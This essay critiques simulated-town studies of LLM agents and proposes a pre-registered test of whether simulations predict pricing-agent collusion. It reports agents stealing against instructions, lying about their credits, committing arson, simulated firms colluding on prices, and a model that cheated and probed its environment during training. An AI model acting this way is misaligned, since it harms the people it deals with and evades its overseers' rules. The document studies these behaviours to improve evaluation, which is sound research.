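The run shows that a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent can steal in retaliation even though its instructions call theft illegal. It can't show how often this happens, because the thousands of actions all belong to one history, in which an early punch or fire may affect everything that follows. The whole town therefore counts as one independent observation. By the formula Andric uses, a result that appears in 15 of 15 runs has a true rate of at least 80%, with 95% confidence. If there is only one run and the result appears in it, the lower bound is 21%.

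Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad outcomes were consistent. This makes the contrast between an orderly Claude town and a violent Gemini town more credible than the claim about Kade. But they give figures for only one run of each town, and they don't report whether Claude agents stole in the other mixed runs. They also decline to rank the models, and the company says in its announcement that it makes no causal claims about them. Fortune nevertheless ran Angelo (2026) under a headline that called Claude the safest.

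The ranking depends on the measure. The Claude town had the most confirmed deception, with 18 deceptive messages. Typically, an agent begged for credits while the town's ledger showed that it had some. The number of distinct lies may be lower, because one lie told to five neighbours counts as five.

A language model first searched the logs for deception. The researchers then checked its findings against the ledger and other records, and kept only 12 of 28 in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. Some of the discarded cases were truthful reports of theft and arson that the model had mistaken for lies. The crime counts are uncertain too. The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown lists 28 arsons by Flora, while the paper's account of the quarrel gives 56.

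The instructions also encouraged conflict and risk-taking. Agents had to maintain their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, though it warned that violence was criminal. One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and Kade's was to take risks that other agents avoided. Few companies would give a customer-service agent such instructions, so these crime rates can't be used to predict how one would behave.

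Mixing the models may have improved some agents' behaviour. Violations made up 4.6% of actions in the all-Grok town but 0.4% of the actions of the three Grok agents in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that law-abiding neighbours restrained them. But those three agents held only three of the ten roles, so their roles could also explain the difference.

### Why simulate at all

Despite these problems, a simulation lets a researcher start two towns from the same state and change only the model or a rule, which no company can do with its real customers. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, for example, enforcing the rules against collusion reduced it far more than a written ban did. The effect may be larger or smaller in real markets, but the comparison is a reason to try enforcement first.

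Simulations also make rare events common enough to study. If an event occurs once in 1,000 weeks of an agent's work, a company has to observe about 3,000 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and somebody may be harmed when it happens. A researcher can restart the simulated town from the moment Kade's home burns, as many times as the budget allows, and compare the results with runs in which the home doesn't burn. Akkil and colleagues designed their platform to stage shocks of this kind, including phishing attacks and sudden shortages.

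Some behaviour in staged settings has also preceded similar behaviour outside them. Waltman and Kaymak's simulated firms learned to restrict their output in 2008, years before margins rose at some German petrol stations that used pricing software. The similarity is loose, since nobody has shown that the stations' programs learned to collude. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had already cheated and probed its surroundings during training. These cases are good reasons to take warnings from staged settings seriously, but they don't show how many other warnings turned out to be wrong. Finding that out requires someone to record predictions in advance and count how many fail.

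### A test of transfer

Suppose an online marketplace is about to let sellers' AI agents set prices in 200 separate local markets. Its operator wants to know how often an agent will propose a price floor to a rival, and whether turning off private messages would help. The operator could test its simulation as follows.

1. **Define the outcome.** The marketplace counts a market if any agent proposes a minimum price to a competitor in the first month. It applies the same definition to simulated and real records, and people check a random sample of both, including records that the software didn't flag.
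2. **Copy the deployment.** The simulated agents get the same model versions, instructions, tools and monitoring as the real ones. The builders vary what they don't know, such as how stubborn the simulated suppliers are. They also vary whether the agents are told about the test, as Chupilkin recommends.
3. **Record the forecasts.** Before launch, the marketplace gives an outside body its predicted rates with and without messages, the uncertainty in each, and the results that would count as failure. It adds a cheaper forecast, for example from testing each agent alone. If the simulation does no better, it wasn't worth building.
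4. **Launch at random.** A random half of the markets get private messages. The marketplace randomises whole markets because agents in the same market affect one another. Software blocks any price agreement before it reaches customers, and only the first proposal in each market counts, since being blocked may change what an agent does next.
5. **Publish the comparison,** whether or not the forecasts were right.

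The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Private messages | Forecast | Markets with a proposal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 30% | 15 of 100 | 9% to 23% |
| Off | 10% | 5 of 100 | 2% to 11% |

The simulation overestimated the rate with messages on, since its 30% lies outside the interval. But it correctly predicted that messages would triple the rate. The marketplace could then use the simulation to choose between designs without relying on its absolute rates.

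To find the source of the error, the marketplace could also take a random sample of real situations from its records and replay them in the simulation. If the agents respond as they did in the real markets, the builders probably misjudged how often such situations arise. If they respond differently, something about how the simulation presents the situations is changing their behaviour, and the first things to check are the simulated people and any signs that the agents are in a test.

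One successful forecast would apply only to these models, instructions and markets. When a developer replaces a model, the marketplace should record a new forecast before the new version goes live.
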